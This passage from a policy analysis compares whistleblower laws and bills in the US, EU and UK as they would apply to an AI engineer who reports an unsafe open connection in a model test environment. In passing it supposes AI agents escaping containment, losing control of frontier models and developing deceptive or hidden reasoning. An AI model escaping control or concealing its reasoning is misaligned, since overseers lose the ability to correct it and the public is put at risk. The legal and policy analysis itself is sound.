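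Many Google DeepMind staff work in London, where British law applies. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no law is broken. It can also protect a disclosure to an outsider with no official role if the worker has already told the employer, believes the information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain and acts reasonably in the circumstances. A London engineer who told her manager and then a reputable evaluator would have an arguable case. Of the laws considered here, British law is the most likely to protect disclosure to such an outsider, for which OpenAI says, in effect, that its employees need permission.

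### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced in 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report to a federal or other regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem.

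The bill would protect reports of three things:

- a violation of federal law in the development or use of AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security

Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about weak security at OpenAI might have fit the second category when he sent it to managers. Including national security also helps the engineer, because escaped agents might threaten government systems without physically hurting anyone.

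Under the bill, a whistleblower who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and legal costs. The company could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into arbitration. The bill also forbids blacklisting and other retaliation after a person has left the company, so it would cover a company that gave false references.

Critics of the bill mostly want to strengthen it. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), would delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" because the bill does not define it. When the engineer first tells her manager about the open connection, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so a lawyer could argue that the company had not yet failed to respond and she had nothing to report. Warning of the danger should be enough to qualify her for protection.

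AIWI also notes that protection stops at former employees and contractors. A colleague who helped prepare the report, or an outside evaluator who lost a contract for passing it on, might have no claim.

The filing deadline is another weakness. The bill requires employees to file a complaint with the Labor Department before they can sue, under the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law that allows 90 days. They then have up to six years to sue, or three from learning the facts, but someone who misses the 90-day deadline might never be able to sue. Congress has already doubled an identical deadline in Sarbanes-Oxley to 180 days.

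Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists the bill's introduction, on 15 May 2025, as its latest action. Rep. Jay Obernolte is the main sponsor of the House version, H.R. 3460, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Because Congress passes that bill every year, usually in December, the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. By early December there was no public sign that the Senate had adopted it. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

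### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much broader proposal on 4 June 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) described it as a way to gather comments before formal introduction. The draft's whistleblower section copies most of S. 1792, including double back pay and the ban on forced arbitration. But it defines an "AI violation" only as a violation of federal law, and leaves out the danger and security categories.

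Bullock calls this a serious defect. He reads the draft as protecting only people who report violations of federal law. State laws, including California's, already protect those people, so on that reading the draft would add little. Trahan's office has signalled that it might fix the problem.

The text may be less narrow than Bullock thinks. The U.S. Congress' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) also protects "any other lawful disclosure" covered by two paragraphs of the law for federal employees, one of which contains the substantial and specific danger test. A court could conclude that Congress meant to extend the test to AI companies, or that the paragraphs concern disclosures by government staff and so add nothing for a private engineer. The first engineer to rely on this provision would not know whether it protected her. Congress could settle the question by adding a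 sentence to the bill.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a narrower bill developed from the draft. It uses the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion for catastrophic risk. It would require large developers to follow their published frameworks, so breaking a framework would violate federal as well as state law. The bill would also count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, whereas SB 53 requires death or injury.

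*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face break-in and pressed for a committee vote in September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action after the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced.

### Objections to a broad danger test

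Employers have reasons to resist a broad danger test. Safety researchers raise concerns so often that almost any of them dismissed for poor work could point to a recent protected warning. The company might then have to prove its reason for the dismissal by clear and convincing evidence. Some managers would therefore avoid dismissing anyone on the team, and others might avoid hiring people who seemed likely to complain.

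This is a real drawback, but the employee still has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. Congress has dealt with a similar problem for federal employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. For reports made in the normal course of that work, they must show that the agency acted in reprisal. A similar rule could cover routine test reports by AI safety staff and leave the stronger protection in place for reports that go over a manager's head. The rule would need careful wording, because many important warnings start as routine test reports.

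A second objection is that judges and juries cannot tell a reasonable fear about AI from an unreasonable one. Experts disagree about many of the risks, and a company could usually find one to testify that the engineer was wrong. But a court only has to decide whether someone with her training could reasonably have believed what she said, not whether she was right. Courts already ask this about engineers and doctors. The question should be fairly easy to answer if she reported an open internet connection, but it would be much harder if she reported that a model's internal reasoning had become deceptive.

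The risk of mistaken warnings is harder to dismiss, since belief-based protection produced more false reports in the experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues. S. 1792 would limit the damage by restricting who can receive a report. A mistaken warning to a regulator takes up some staff time, whereas one to a newspaper could damage a company that had done nothing wrong. The federal employees' law has no such limit, which is why it could protect Chambers when she spoke to a journalist. Its long history is therefore an imperfect guide to how the same test would work under S. 1792.

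A lower threshold with a short list of recipients for reports seems a better way to limit the burden of trivial claims than SB 53's high threshold. The high threshold reduces the number of these claims, but an employee has to estimate casualties before she speaks. It is hard to predict whether a danger would seriously injure 40 people or 50, and an employee who is unsure whether it meets the threshold has a good reason to stay silent.

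### Federal pre-emption

A federal law could also remove some existing protection. The Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Bullock thinks this would cover California's SB 53, the frontier laws of New York and Illinois, and many future laws. He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, so legislators could not save it by rewording it.

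Laws of general application, such as section 1102.5 in California and section 740 in New York, would survive. SB 53's whistleblower chapter is less certain to. A judge could decide either way, because the chapter regulates how companies treat employees rather than how they train models, but it applies only to AI developers.

Even if section 1102.5 survived, the engineer might lose its protection for a time. The section covers her because SB 53 makes it unlawful for a developer to ignore its published framework. The federal draft would create a similar duty but give developers a year after enactment to comply, while its ban on state laws has no such delay. For up to a year, her company might have no duty under either law to follow its framework, and a report that it had failed to do so might no longer concern a violation of law. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state rules in force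 until the federal ones began.

The draft has not become law, and Bullock himself opposes it in its present form because of the pre-emption clause. In December 2025 President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force until a court or Congress acts.

### One warning under each law

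The table covers the engineer's three reports. Each answer applies if she meets the condition in the second column and, in the rows for New York, the European Union and Britain, if she also works there.

| Law | Condition for protecting her | Manager | Private evaluator | State authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, whistleblower chapter | A role in managing risk, which she lacks | No | No | No |
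| California, section 1102.5 | Reasonable belief that a law is broken, such as the duty to follow the framework | Yes | No | Yes |
| New York, section 740 | Reasonable belief in a broken law or a substantial and specific danger | Yes | No | Yes |
| Federal contractor laws | Employer has a federal contract, and the danger qualifies | Yes, if the manager handles misconduct | No | Perhaps, if it is a law enforcement agency |
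| Sarbanes-Oxley | Listed company, and the flaw points to securities fraud | Yes | No | No |
| Dodd-Frank | A report of a securities violation to the SEC, which she has not made | No | No | No |
| False Claims Act | She is trying to stop fraud on the government | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| EU directive | Reasonable belief in a breach of the AI Act | Yes | Usually no | Yes |
| British law | Reasonable belief in a danger to health or safety, or a breach of the law | Yes | Possibly, since she told her manager first | Yes, if it is the designated regulator |
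| S. 1792 (not law) | A failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Probably | No | Yes, if it is a regulator or law enforcement agency |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | A violation of federal law, or perhaps a danger | Yes | No | Yes, if it is a regulator or law enforcement agency |

In San Francisco, the law protects her when she talks to her manager, provided she can connect the open environment to a broken law. It doesn't protect her when she contacts the evaluator, but it does when she writes to the Attorney General. If she were on the safety team, SB 53 would also cover her reports to her manager and the Attorney General, as long as the danger was catastrophic or the company had broken SB 53's rules.

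Her conversation with the evaluator is unprotected, and it could also weaken her claim that the company retaliated against her for reporting to the Attorney General. Suppose the company dismisses her a month later for sharing confidential information. She can argue that her report to the Attorney General contributed to the decision. But the company can answer that it dismisses everyone who shares such information with outsiders, and if it has good records of doing so, it may meet even the clear-and-convincing standard. Had she not talked to the evaluator, the company would have needed another reason. Under these laws she would be safer going from her manager directly to the Attorney General, even if the evaluator understands the problem better.

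She should also put the warning in writing and name the rule she thinks the company has broken. "This environment isn't safe" may be protected in New York but not in California. "This environment breaks section 4 of our published framework" is much more likely to be protected in both states, if the framework does contain such a promise.

Legislators could make it safer for employees to report to an evaluator without protecting disclosures to every private group. The Great American AI Act would create licensed auditors, subject to rules against conflicts of interest, and require them to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Attorney General within seven days. But its whistleblower section does not list these auditors among the people who can receive a protected report. Adding them would give employees a technically competent recipient and address much of the concern about how well private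 organisations guard secrets.

### Why awards fit safety reports badly

None of these AI-specific laws and bills would pay the engineer for her information, and copying the SEC's programme would not help much. The SEC pays only in cases with penalties above $1 million, and a single violation of SB 53 carries a penalty of at most $1 million, so it would never qualify. Even without that minimum, the SEC's top share of 30% would come to at most $300,000, far less than the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked. If the company had broken no rule, there would be no penalty and therefore no award, however serious the danger.

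Suppose the engineer has $1.5 million in shares that she would lose if dismissed, and puts the chance of dismissal at 20%. Her expected loss is $300,000. If there is a 10% chance that the Attorney General wins a case and the state collects the maximum fine, an award of 30% of the fine is worth $30,000 to her on average. With these invented numbers, the award would have to be ten times as large to match her expected loss.

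Larger fines would change this calculation. The audit rules in the Great American AI Act count each day of a violation separately, so a 60-day breach could bring fines of up to $60 million, and a share of 10–30% would be $6–18 million. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, and a 10% share would be €60 million, though the directive does not require awards. But large fines help only when a company has broken an existing rule. The engineer would also be paid only after a long case, and she may need money soon after she loses her job.

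A fixed award would separate the payment from the penalty. A government body could pay, say, $500,000 once its experts confirmed that a reported danger was real and serious, whether or not the company had broken a rule. If the employee thought the chance of confirmation was 60%, the award would be worth $300,000 to her, enough to balance the risk in the example. Software companies already do something similar with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws before anyone exploits them, with larger payments for more serious flaws.

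Bug bounties work because the finder can demonstrate the flaw. The engineer can do the same by showing the inspectors an open connection. A researcher who thinks a new design hides a model's reasoning may be unable to prove it for years, and a panel that had to decide quickly would probably refuse the award or pay for weak arguments. Fixed awards would favour warnings about security and skipped tests over warnings about a model's internal workings, which could be more important.

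Awards could also tempt an employee to leave a flaw open until it was serious enough to earn more money, or tempt a friend to report a flaw the employee had created. The body could refuse to pay anyone who caused or concealed the problem, and require a prompt internal report unless the employee had good reason to fear making one. It would still have to investigate many claims from people who stood to gain half a million dollars.

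A fund that replaced lost income would tempt people less, because nobody would profit from a report. It could pay a dismissed employee's salary and legal costs while a retaliation case was pending, and recover the money from the company if the employee won. Complaints about workplace safety rose when American states increased unemployment benefits, so the fund would probably encourage some people to speak. It would help employees whose wealth is mostly in shares less, unless it also covered part of their lost equity.

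Large AI developers, rather than taxpayers, could fund whistleblower awards. The Great American AI Act would let a federal agency charge these developers fees to cover its testing, transparency and auditing work, and Congress could extend those fees to a whistleblower fund. Twenty $500,000 awards a year would cost $10 million, or $2 million per developer if five split the bill equally. That is a small sum for companies of this size. It would be harder to find reviewers who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies for their next job.
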